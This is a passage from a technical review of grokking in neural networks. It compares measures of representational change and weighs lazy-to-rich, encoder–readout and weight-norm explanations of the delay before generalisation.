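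The conclusion holds for grokking in general, but it does not establish what causes the delay in a neural network, where these mechanisms are present. Each round of the machine solves a whole regression problem, so its eight-round plateau has no direct equivalent in training steps.

Mallinar and colleagues found similar circulant features in networks with one hidden layer, and used two measures to track how they formed. Circulant deviation is the variation of the entries along each stripe, divided by the sum of the block's squared entries, and is zero for a perfect circulant. Alignment is the cosine similarity between the current average gradient outer product and the final one. Alignment improved almost linearly from the start of training, which they take as evidence against an initial lazy phase. But for addition and subtraction, circulant deviation began to improve only after a delay,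 so the evidence against a lazy phase is mixed for modular addition, the task on which Mohamadi and colleagues had found one.

### Measures that need the solution first

All of these measures require knowing the finished solution. The parallelogram index doesn't carry over even from ordinary addition to modular addition. Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest excluded loss, but it still assumes that the solution consists of waves.

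Modular multiplication shows how hard it can be to find the right measure. The matrix M that the recursive feature machine learns for this task has no visible stripes until the numbers are reordered as powers of a single number. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 4 × 3 becomes 2² × 2³ = 2⁵, which is 2 modulo 5. Mallinar and colleagues knew from group theory to try this order, but the equivalent step might be impossible to guess on a less familiar task.

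Alignment avoids the problem by comparing the network with its own final state, but it eventually rises in any run that converges, including one that only memorises. A rise therefore shows progress towards generalisation only if the final network is known to generalise.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much simpler quantity, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and reports that it follows the test loss closely. Computing it still requires knowing the order of the numbers, and a fall in the distance is hard to interpret. At k = 52 in Nanda and colleagues' network, consecutive numbers are 166° apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle. The distance could therefore fall mainly because weight decay shrinks all the embeddings.

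To use a measure during a run whose outcome is still unknown, researchers need one that requires no knowledge of the task.

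## Measures of representational change that work on any task

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts several existing progress measures to a task in which a network must decide whether two integers have the same parity. One of these, restricted loss, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. More general measures use the network's gradients or activations, sometimes together with the labels, and need no theory of how the network solves the task.

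### The kernel, its starting point and the labels

The distance of the NTK from its start is the simplest of these. Let K₀ be the matrix of NTK values between a fixed set of inputs before training, and Kₜ the same matrix at time t. The distance is

‖Kₜ − K₀‖,

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. If it stays near zero, the network is still in the lazy regime. A rise means that the kernel has changed, for better or worse. The distance also rises if every entry shrinks by the same factor, which weight decay alone can cause.

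Kernel–label alignment compares the kernel with the labels y instead:

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²).

With labels of +1 and −1, the numerator adds the kernel values for pairs with the same label and subtracts those for pairs with different labels. The denominator removes the overall scale. A high score means the network treats inputs with the same label as similar.

As an example, four inputs have labels y = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the kernel starts as the identity matrix, so no input resembles any other. The numerator is then 4, ‖K‖ is 2 and ‖y‖² is 4, which gives 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5. For K = yyᵀ, the numerator is 16 and ‖K‖ is 4, which gives 16/(4 × 4) = 1. The last row below uses a grouping unrelated to the labels, z = (1, −1, 1, −1).

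| Kernel | Distance from the identity | Alignment with y |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Twice the identity | 2 | 0.5 |
| yyᵀ | 3.46 | 1 |
| zzᵀ | 3.46 | 0 |

The kernels yyᵀ and zzᵀ are equally far from the start, but only yyᵀ helps with the task.

Alignment scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. The identity kernel, for example, scores 1/√n on n inputs, which is 0.5 on four inputs and 0.1 on 100. Adding 3 to every entry of yyᵀ lowers its score from 1 to 0.32, although the grouping is the same. Centring the kernel, which subtracts its row and column averages, removes the effect of the added constant.

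Alignment can also miss progress. In sparse parity, each input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of a few of them, say x₁x₂x₃. Suppose the kernel changes from one that uses every coordinate to x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ + x₃x₃′. The kernel now depends only on the three coordinates that determine the label, but its alignment with the label over all possible inputs is exactly zero, because the label is uncorrelated with any single coordinate.

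### CKA between two sets of representations

CKA uses almost the same formula to compare two sets of representations of the same inputs, for example from two stages of training. Subtract the average representation from each set, and let K₁ and K₂ be the matrices of inner products between inputs within each set. In the linear version,

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. Replacing K₂ with yyᵀ gives kernel–label alignment, which is why some papers call both CKA. But a CKA score between two checkpoints contains no labels.

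CKA between each checkpoint and the end of the same run has the same weakness as Mallinar and colleagues' alignment measure. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe made this comparison for one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. In one group of 15 networks, Howe forced the weight norm to follow a path recorded from other runs, and none of them generalised. Their CKA with the final representation was still high, because the representation had frozen at memorisation.

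### The kernel's main directions

A single score hides which functions the kernel favours. Its top eigenfunctions, those with the largest eigenvalues, show this.

*Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* (Bautiste, Bachmann and colleagues, 2024) followed these eigenfunctions through training. While the network was overfitting, the top eigenfunctions didn't match the inputs that determine the label. They began to match them at about the time test accuracy began to rise. Measuring alignment with the labels could miss this kind of change, but recognising it in the eigenfunctions requires knowing which inputs matter.

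Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, compared the kernel with the Fourier features of modular addition. In one network, which had 512 hidden units that square their input and was trained on addition modulo 29, the trained kernel had two clear groups of 56 strong directions each. One group matched the Fourier features of a and b, and the other matched those of a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second group scored 26.5 with the features of a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random directions.

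The match with waves in a and b existed before training. Part of this network's kernel is zero unless two pairs share a number in the same position, and that alone produces waves in a and b. A close match between a trained kernel and Fourier features therefore does not by itself show that training created them.

The match with waves in a + b did grow during training, smoothly and fastest around epoch 75, when test accuracy was starting to climb. The 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies, can be combined to give any function of the answer that averages to zero. In this network, matching the waves therefore amounts to matching the labels, which can be measured without knowing about Fourier features. That isn't true of Lin's one-layer transformer, which used only two frequencies. Its match with waves in a + b also grew fastest near the start of the transition.

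Lin notes that these results are correlational. Lin also tested the kernel beyond arithmetic, on Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model. Its top directions picked out 13 of 14 grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. Lin looked only at the finished model, so this result doesn't show when the features formed.

### When the kernel moves too early

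In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) found that in image classification the NTK moved well away from its starting point long before test accuracy improved, so generalisation did not simply follow from leaving the lazy regime. Manifold capacity, a measure of how easily the classes can be told apart in the representation, rose rapidly at the same time as test accuracy. Networks that generalised without a delay showed no such sharp rise in capacity.

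Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, explain how to calculate this capacity. Split the classes at random into two groups, project the representation onto randomly chosen dimensions, and find how many dimensions a linear boundary needs to separate the groups (the critical dimension). The capacity is the number of classes divided by this number. If ten classes need 20 dimensions, it is 0.5, and if they need only five, it is 2. It is roughly

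(1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the spread of each class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which the class varies. Going from R = 1 and D = 10 to R = 0.5 and D = 5 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 1. In an image classifier that they made more or less lazy by changing its output scale, capacity increased more during training when the network was further into the rich regime.

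Zheng and colleagues' result counts against the strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which leaving the lazy regime ends the plateau. It fits a looser version, in which the network leaves the lazy regime and then takes a long time to build useful features. The late change in the NTK that Mohamadi and colleagues found on modular addition fits either version.

The close timing of changes in capacity and accuracy is not very surprising, because capacity measures how well a linear boundary can separate the classes, and the readout uses a linear boundary to classify. Accuracy could still be low while capacity is high if the readout failed to use a good representation. Training a new readout on the same representation would show whether this had happened.

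### How many directions the representation uses

Other measures ignore the classes and count dimensions. Take the covariance matrix of the representation over many inputs. Its eigenvalues λ are the variances along the representation's main directions. The participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

Four eigenvalues of 1 give 4, and eigenvalues of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2. Eigenvalues of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/10, or 1.6, because the weaker direction counts for less. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies the same formula to weight matrices, with squared singular values in place of λ.

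Spectral entropy uses each direction's share of the variance, p = λ/Σλ. Divided by its maximum for d dimensions, it is

−Σ p log p / log d.

The normalised entropy of the eigenvalues is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when a single direction has all the variance. For example, the eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.5, and 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.41.

A fall in either measure means the variance has become concentrated in fewer directions, which may or may not be useful. Neither measure has a correct final value, because representations with different values can support perfect accuracy. For example, a network that solves addition modulo 97 with five equally strong frequencies uses ten directions, so its participation ratio is 10. A representation with 97 tight clusters, one for each answer and all equally far apart, would also support perfect accuracy, but its ratio would be 96.

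Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, make the most detailed case that falling entropy can warn of coming generalisation. They trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the table. Entropy fell through the plateau, and in every run it dropped by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%. The drop came an average of 1,020 steps before that point, and the runs took an average of 14,360 steps to generalise.

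They also propose that entropy must fall below a critical value, 0.609, before the network generalises. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation in the same ten runs, so they could not have set it beforehand. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalised while still above the threshold. Their formula for the time left before generalisation explains about half of the variation, with an error range of roughly 6,000 steps either way. They report a much smaller error of about 4%, but this applies just before generalisation, when a forecast is no longer much use.

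Truong and colleagues also found that entropy can fall without the network generalising. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The representation had become concentrated but barely matched the Fourier features of the answer. They conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, although ten successful runs of one kind of network can't establish that it is necessary in general.

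*Less is More* (2025) reports a better separation between successful and failed runs with a local version of dimension, which counts the directions in which nearby hidden states differ. On modular addition, this local dimension dropped in the runs that grokked. In the two that didn't, which were trained on 10% and 15% of the data, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. Two failed runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but many studies include none. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), for example, describes a collapse in dimension across all successful runs but doesn't show how often the same thing happens in unsuccessful ones.

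The timing also depends on where researchers measure. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks effective rank, which is e raised to the unnormalised spectral entropy, here computed from the singular values of a weight matrix. In a network without attention, the effective rank of the first layer's weights rose during memorisation, kept rising as the network generalised, and began to fall only once test accuracy had reached 95%.

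Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found a similar lag in number embeddings. Two networks had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 when their test accuracy rose. With more training, the first never fully generalised and its rank stayed near 42, while the second's rank fell to about 12. Measuring rank only at the transition would have missed this difference. In transformers, 87% of the compression was complete by the time the network generalised, but only 25% was complete when layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, was added. So a late fall in rank may reflect the architecture more than how the network learned the task.

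### Class separation as an early warning

The ratio of between-class to within-class spread does use the labels. Suppose a one-dimensional representation puts two inputs of one class at 1 and 3, and two of another class at 5 and 7. The class averages are 2 and 6, so the squared distance between them is 16. Each input is 1 away from its class average, so the mean squared distance within classes is 1, and the ratio is 16. If we add a second coordinate that is +10 for one member of each class and −10 for the other, the ratio drops to 16/101, or about 0.16. A readout could still separate the classes by ignoring the new coordinate, so a low ratio is weak evidence that a representation is bad.

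Howe used a related measure, the average cosine similarity within classes minus the average between classes. All 51 networks that generalised had first passed a low threshold on either this measure or Fourier concentration. That test is easy to pass, and it doesn't show how often class clustering appears in networks that fail to generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) also finds that clustering begins before generalisation, but argues that networks can generalise without it.

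*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses the spread ratio as an alarm. It divides the mean squared distance between class averages by the mean squared distance of held-out inputs from their own class average, and the alarm triggers when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. A relative threshold makes sense because the averages of small classes differ by chance. With about 15 test inputs per class, as in the modulo 97 runs, even random representations would give a ratio of about 0.14.

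On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before 95% test accuracy in all eight runs. The lead averaged 950 steps and ranged from 500 to 1,300, in networks that took between 4,200 and 5,900 steps to generalise. In all eight runs, the weight norm fell below its own threshold only after that point. Golwala also tried addition, division, other moduli, deeper transformers and permutations of five objects, mostly with one run per setting. The lead was 2,900 steps for division and 14,800 for permutations, but in the permutation run the weight norm also gave a warning, 12,600 steps ahead. The alarm can come 500 or 14,800 steps early, so it is little help in predicting when the plateau will end.

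The time between the alarm and 95% accuracy probably overstates how early the warning comes. In another five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was between 32% and 37% in three runs, 7% in one and 99% in the other. Chance is about 1%. Test accuracy may well have been rising already when the alarm went off, in which case an alarm set at 5% test accuracy might have worked nearly as well.

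The larger gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. Every network that Golwala trained without interference eventually generalised, so the experiments can't show how often ILDR rises in a network that never will. Some alarms also came late. With 40% of the table as training data, the network reached 95% accuracy at step 3,000 and the alarm followed 500 steps later. Golwala attributes this to the short plateau, but the alarm uses the ratio at step 3,000 as its baseline, so it couldn't have come before then. Each evaluation also took about as long as 25 to 40 training steps.

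Golwala then changed the training settings when the alarm went off. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth of its value left two of three networks below 95% accuracy at step 20,000, so the alarm doesn't guarantee generalisation. The experiment didn't include the same changes at other times for comparison, so it can't show that the alarm marks a special moment in training.

### Movement towards the task

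The NTK's distance from its initial value shows only that the features changed, and the participation ratio and spectral entropy show only whether they became more or less concentrated. CKA with the final checkpoint shows whether the features moved towards those at the end of the run, when the network may still be memorising. Kernel–label alignment, class separation and manifold capacity can show whether the features became better suited to the task. The kernel's main directions can also show this if researchers know what to compare them with.

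This holds only for inputs outside the training set. A network could give all training examples with the same label an identical representation and still scatter unseen inputs at random. On the training set, its within-class spread would be zero and its class separation unlimited. Measures of progress on the task therefore need held-out labels, and anyone who has those can also compute the test loss. Golwala compared ILDR with the weight norm and a gradient signal, but a comparison with the test loss would be more useful, because the test loss takes less compute and also changes smoothly.

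## A slow encoder and a fast readout

Low test accuracy can mean that a network's encoder separates the classes badly, or that its readout makes poor use of a good representation. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues measure the two parts separately and conclude that the encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly fits the training examples with whatever representation it has. On this account, the plateau in test accuracy lasts until the representation is good enough that a readout fitted to the training examples also works on new ones.

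### Measuring the two parts

For the encoder, they use the critical dimension, which is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the representation keeps the classes linearly separable at least half the time. Manifold capacity is calculated from it, and a lower critical dimension is better. They compare classes in pairs, with 30 examples from each. A linear boundary in n dimensions can separate 2n randomly labelled random points about half the time, so 60 points with no class structure have a critical dimension of about 30. If each class shrank to a single point, the critical dimension would be about 1.

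The critical dimension can change even when the accuracy of the best possible readout doesn't. Suppose two classes are centred at +2 and −2 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however widely the classes spread along a second axis. Now project the points onto a line at 45° to both axes. If the standard deviation along the second axis is also 1, the best accuracy on this line is 92%. If it is 5, the best accuracy is only 65%. The wider spread leaves fewer directions useful for telling the classes apart.

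In their earlier work on manifold capacity, Chou and colleagues varied how rich the training of two-layer networks was. When they repeated the experiment with five levels of richness, ranking the networks by critical dimension gave the correct order throughout training, while ranking them by weight change or kernel–label alignment gave some errors later on. They had also proved that, in a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, a larger first gradient step gives higher capacity and test accuracy, though the proof covers only that step.

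The network's readout can be checked by training a new one, called a linear probe, on the frozen encoder, using the same training examples and strong weight decay. If the probe does much better on test examples than the network's own readout, the representation is better than the network's accuracy suggests.

They also measure kernel–label alignment for the last-layer NTK, which uses only the gradients with respect to the readout. The gradient of an output v · h(x) with respect to v is h(x), so this kernel is h(x) · h(x′). Suppose the encoder is frozen, the readout starts at zero and the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. The gradient of half the summed squared error is then −Σᵢ yᵢh(xᵢ). With very small steps, the loss initially falls at a rate equal to the squared length of this vector:

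|Σᵢ yᵢh(xᵢ)|² = yᵀKy.

This is the numerator of kernel–label alignment, so high alignment means that a new readout would learn quickly at first. Chou and colleagues subtract alignment on test examples from alignment on training examples. They interpret a positive difference as a sign that updates to the readout favour the training examples.

### How much the encoder improves before test accuracy rises

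They studied three tasks. Modular addition used p = 113 and only the 6,328 pairs with a > b, so a network couldn't get a test pair right by having seen the same numbers in the opposite order. Permutation composition used all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five objects. In sparse parity, each input had 40 coordinates, three of which determined the label. They trained a one-block transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of fully connected layers) on each task, with three random starts per network. They defined the onset of generalisation as the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its final level, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity, where guessing gives 50%.

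The critical dimension fell before the onset in all six combinations of task and network, so the features were already changing by then. Roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training data, and roughly 5–50% on test data, came before the onset.

The test figures are more informative than the training figures, because an encoder can pull training examples of the same class together by memorising them. The test figures vary widely, and 5% is close to what fixed features would give. Both sets of figures include the time before the network had fitted its training set, so not all of the early improvement happened on the plateau. The sparse-parity transformer clearly grokked from only one of its three random starts, so its average is weak evidence about grokking.

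Whether the improvement looks gradual also depends on the scale. For pairs of classes, manifold capacity is 2 divided by the critical dimension. Suppose the critical dimension falls from 30 to 10 before the onset and from 10 to 2 afterwards. Then 71% of the fall comes before the onset. Capacity rises from 0.07 to 0.2 and then to 1, so only 14% of its rise comes before the onset. This could partly explain why Zheng and colleagues saw capacity jump together with test accuracy, although they also studied different tasks.

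The encoder also improves early by another measure. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, transformers trained with an added push towards the correct structure began clustering inputs by answer thousands of epochs before their test accuracy jumped.

### Whether the readout is to blame

In the MLP trained on permutations, the gap in alignment peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network generalised. In the other combinations, the gap was also typically largest after the network had fitted the training set and before the onset of generalisation. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence that the readout is biased towards the training examples during the plateau.

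However, the last-layer NTK is built entirely from the representation h(x) and doesn't include the readout. A positive gap means that the encoder groups training examples by label better than it groups test examples, so the encoder itself is biased towards the training set. The gap can't show that the trained readout adds to that bias. The probe is a more direct test. If a new readout trained on the same examples also failed on test examples during the plateau, the main problem would be the representation. If it succeeded, the problem would be the network's own readout.

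As a control, they changed the settings until each network generalised without a plateau, and the gap became much smaller. These were the main changes:

| Network | Output scale | Learning rate | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, MLP | 1 → 0.005 | 0.0005 → 0.01 | 3,164 → 3,797 |
| Modular addition, transformer | 2 → 0.3 | 0.0005 → 0.0033 | 3,797 (unchanged) |
| Permutations, MLP | 1 → 0.01 | 0.001 (unchanged) | 6,000 → 10,800 |
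| Permutations, transformer | 1 → 0.1 | 0.001 → 0.01 | 5,760 → 10,800 |
| Sparse parity, MLP | 1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 1 | 1,200 → 5,000 |
| Sparse parity, transformer | 1 (unchanged) | 0.001 → 0.0005 | 1,000 → 5,000 |

Five of the six controls used more training data, which reduces overfitting in almost any model. The size of the two sets can also affect the gap directly. In the permutation MLP that grokked, a representation in which every example is equally unrelated to every other would have an alignment of about 14% of the maximum on the 6,000 training pairs and 12% on the 8,400 test pairs. In the control, with 10,800 training pairs and 3,600 test pairs, the figures would be about 10% and 18%. The gap would be positive in one case and negative in the other before either network had learned anything. The controls show that the gap accompanies grokking in these set-ups, but a comparison with the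 same data and learning rate would be more convincing.

### Is a slow encoder a lazy one?

The critical dimension falls early, and Zheng and colleagues found that the NTK also moves early in image classification. Both findings count against a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich theory, in which the features stay nearly fixed until test accuracy begins to rise. Chou and colleagues add that kernel–label alignment doesn't always rise steadily during training, although it did in the two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues.

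Kumar and colleagues can reply that laziness is a matter of how fast the features change. In their theory, the output scale α sets that rate, and the features stay exactly fixed only in the limit of infinite α. The theory therefore predicts some improvement in the representation before the onset for any real network. A falling critical dimension doesn't settle whether early training is lazy in their sense. To find out, researchers have to check whether the network behaves like its linearised version while it fits the training set. Kumar and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for the one-layer transformer, and the result counts against a long lazy phase.

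The theory becomes harder to refute if it allows slow change at any stage. But it would still be wrong about a network whose representation was already good during the plateau, because late feature learning couldn't have ended the delay. Both sides agree that useful features form too slowly to help at first. They disagree about whether the early phase is close enough to kernel regression for the initial NTK to predict what the network does.

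The measures may also differ because they respond to different parts of the representation. In Bautiste and colleagues' sparse-parity experiment, the NTK's top eigenfunctions began to match the relevant inputs only at about the time test accuracy rose. The critical dimension depends on every direction in the last hidden layer, so it could fall because of changes that are still too weak to appear in the kernel's strongest directions.

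### Features and output scale in a transformer

Singh and colleagues also found that features change throughout training in their one-layer transformers on modular addition. The effective rank of the representation and the rate at which its eigenvalues fall off both kept changing, and networks that generalised sooner reached a compressed representation sooner. They conclude that these transformers are mainly in the rich regime from early on. They measured only training pairs, to check whether the network fits them lazily. Their results are good evidence that the features change, but don't show that the early changes help with unseen pairs. The test-data results of Chou and colleagues are more relevant to that question.

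They also changed the length of the plateau, without changing the task, by moving layer normalisation to different places. The network generalised soonest when they applied it to the inputs of the transformer's MLP block. Applying it only to the inputs of the attention layer helped slightly. Within the attention layer, queries and keys determine how much each position counts, and values carry the content that attention passes on. Normalising only the inputs to the values sped up generalisation a lot, while normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys prevented it within 10,000 epochs. How quickly a network fitted its training pairs didn't predict how soon it generalised.

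Singh and colleagues argue that normalisation helps because, without it, the MLP block can use the length of its input vector as a shortcut to memorise training pairs. To test this, they recalculated the training loss at each step with every such vector scaled to length 1. This raised the loss a lot while the network was memorising, but less as it generalised. The test is crude because shrinking the input to a ReLU block without bias terms also shrinks everything the block adds to the output. The faster generalisation with normalised inputs is better evidence for the shortcut. If they are right, part of the memorisation takes place inside the encoder, which would be consistent with the last-layer NTK's bias towards training examples.

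Singh and colleagues also found that the effect of α reversed when they held the learning rate η constant instead of using the 1/α² rule. The rule is meant to make the outputs change at the same speed for every α. With AdamW, however, each weight moves by roughly η per step whatever α is, so the outputs change by roughly αη. Keeping their speed constant would require η to be proportional to 1/α.

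With the 1/α² rule, networks with a large α are slow in every respect. With a constant η, their outputs change faster. Neither comparison isolates the effect of laziness. The reversal could be partly due to this difference in speed, as well as to the sharper output probabilities that Singh and colleagues point to. They are right that the original transformer experiment can't establish a lazy-to-rich transition, but their own comparison doesn't rule one out. They limit their conclusions to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimisers.

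The same problem affects the controls in the table. Chou and colleagues divide the learning rate by the output scale, which is closer to the right correction for AdamW. But this, too, changes the effect of weight decay. The modular-addition transformer is the only network whose control used the same amount of data. Its learning rate rose 6.7-fold at the same weight decay setting of 1, so 1/(ηλ) fell from 2,000 steps to 300. Stronger decay alone could have removed much of its plateau. (The appendix describes a large output scale as making training richer in one place and lazier in another. The second description agrees with the theory of lazy training.)

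### MNIST with enlarged initial weights

Chou and colleagues used their tools to study the best-known example of grokking on images and reached a different interpretation of it. In *Omnigrok*, a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images from enlarged initial weights fitted its training set long before its test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial weights six times their usual size and trained for 200,000 epochs.

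Before the onset, the representation got worse. The probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, the opposite of what happened on the three algorithmic tasks. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, so a new readout with strong weight decay would have overfitted less on the same features. The evidence that the readout was at fault is therefore more direct here. Chou and colleagues call this pattern spurious grokking, because the late rise in test accuracy follows damage to the representation and a badly fitted readout.

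The large initial outputs are a likely cause of the damage. The network has three weight matrices and ReLU units, so multiplying every matrix by six makes the outputs 6³ = 216 times as large. The targets are 0 and 1, so training has to cancel these outputs first, and it may disrupt useful features in doing so. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the signs of damage disappeared. That control changed both the initial weights and the amount of data, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

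The network's final accuracy is also poor, at around 80% on test images. Chou and colleagues note that a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, easily gets near 98%, but they don't state how many training images that figure is based on. Support vector machines typically reach this level when trained on all 60,000 images, so some of the difference may come from having 60 times as much data. A fairer comparison would train both methods on the same 1,000 images.

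The example still counts as grokking by the usual definition, since test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training set. But it is weak evidence about how useful features form. *Omnigrok* used it to extend a weight-norm explanation from arithmetic to images. If the diagnosis is right, a falling norm may simply help the network recover from a bad start. *Omnigrok* itself calls enlarging the initial weights "a bit artificial" and finds that accuracy on MNIST depends only weakly on learning a better representation.

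The same doubt applies to the MNIST result of Kumar and colleagues, who removed the delay by lowering α. A lower α may have worked by preventing the early damage, in which case the network didn't have to learn new features late in training. A lazy phase should also leave the representation nearly unchanged, but here it got worse. Running the probe on their networks at several values of α would help separate the two explanations. It would also show whether the representation ends up better than before training, and if it doesn't, the late rise in accuracy on MNIST required no new features.

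## Explanations based on the weights

The weight-norm theory that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark propose in *Omnigrok* led to the MNIST experiment. According to the theory, networks generalise well at a moderate weight norm, and the plateau lasts until weight decay has shrunk the weights to that norm.

### Training and test loss at a fixed norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark measure how the training and test losses depend on the norm of the weight vector. They hold the norm constant while training changes only the vector's direction, record both losses at the end, and repeat this for many norms.

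The training loss plotted against the weight norm is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to produce the right outputs, and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm w_c. Well above w_c, training therefore finds weights that fit the training set but fail on the test set.

A network that starts in this region fits its training data quickly. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, and weight decay is the main force left. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, the norm falls from w₀ as w₀e^(−ηλt) and reaches w_c after about

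t = ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps.

They tested this on a small network that had to copy another network's outputs from 100 examples. The test loss was lowest when the weights had about their usual initial size, so they started some networks at twice that size. At their learning rate of 0.0003, the formula gives about 77,000 steps for a weight decay of 0.03 and 2,300 for a weight decay of 1. In the experiment, the network never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with weak decay and generalised much sooner with strong decay. The time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on it. Networks that started at half the usual size generalised quickly whatever the weight decay.

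One can always increase a network's norm by adding weights that have no effect on its outputs, so training loss can't rise with the norm, and solutions that generalise exist at large norms too. Test loss rises on the right-hand side of the U because training usually finds other solutions first. The U therefore depends on the training method as well as the norm, and *Omnigrok* describes the shape as common in practice but not provably universal.

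### Images, text and molecules

Networks usually start with a weight norm at or below w_c, which would explain why grokking is rare and why the MNIST experiment needed enlarged initial weights to produce it. The experiment also used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, because more data widens the range of norms at which the network generalises, which shortens or removes the delay.

With initial weights nine times their usual size, the delay before generalisation on MNIST was proportional to 1/λ for weight decays λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalised sooner than this relationship predicts, so something other than weight decay must have helped. Chou and colleagues found that the representation first gets worse in this set-up, which doesn't contradict the timing.

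The same method gave a weaker delay on film reviews. A network trained on 1,000 reviews from weights six times the usual size fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000. In a third experiment, a network predicted a property of molecules from weights three times the usual size, and its test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000, even though the run had no weight decay. *Omnigrok* attributes the drop to implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training method itself to favour certain solutions. This may be right, but the formula then has no known rate to replace ηλ.

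Modular addition shows delayed generalisation even without enlarged initial weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the representation, arguing that a decoder needs larger weights for random number embeddings than for orderly ones because it has to handle about p² separate cases instead of about p. A normal starting norm is therefore too large for orderly embeddings. In a simplified model of ordinary addition, the weights first shrink with little change in the representation. Once they are barely large enough to fit the training set, further shrinking would raise the training loss, and this pushes the embeddings into order. Both stages take a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

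This version is much more plausible for arithmetic than the simple one, but it is no longer an alternative to feature learning. Weight decay pushes the network to change, but the late rise in test accuracy still requires a better representation.

### A formula for the delay

If networks generalise when their weight norm reaches a certain value, the norm at generalisation should be about the same however long they take. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports this pattern for addition modulo 59. With training sets of 30% to 65% of the addition table, the norm at generalisation was always between 54.8 and 56.4. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalise about sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%.

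The norm fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3. A fixed threshold set by the task would not change with weight decay. In the same paper, networks held at other norms still generalised, though at different times.

In Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the formula uses the squared norm V. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is close to 1 − 2ηλ. Let V_mem be the squared norm when the network has fitted its training set and V* its value when the network generalises. Then

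delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*)/(2κηλ).

For plain gradient descent with a negligible training gradient, κ is 1. If η = 0.001, λ = 1 and V has to fall to a quarter of its value, the delay is (log 4)/0.002, or about 690 steps. Since V is the squared norm, the norm falls by half, and this is the same calculation as in *Omnigrok*.

AdamW keeps taking appreciable steps even when the gradient is small, which slows the fall in V. For one-layer transformers, Truong and colleagues measured κ ≈ 0.24, which raises the delay in the example to about 2,900 steps. They cannot calculate κ from the optimiser's settings, and it ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across four architectures.

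They measured κ and V* in one setting and used them to predict the delay in 26 other runs, in which only the learning rate and weight decay differed. The average error was 17.7% over a 41-fold range of delays, which is about as low as possible because delays vary by about 20% even between runs with identical settings. With other moduli included, the average error rose to 23.3%, and the error for p = 53 was 67%.

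These successful predictions are good evidence for the formula's 1/(ηλ) factor but weak evidence for its dependence on the norm. The ratio V*/V_mem varied fairly little within an architecture, so its logarithm was nearly constant and the formula was close to a constant divided by ηλ. When Truong and colleagues fitted the delay against the logarithm of a similar norm ratio, they got an exponent of −0.91, where the law implies 1, and the fit explained only 8% of the variation.

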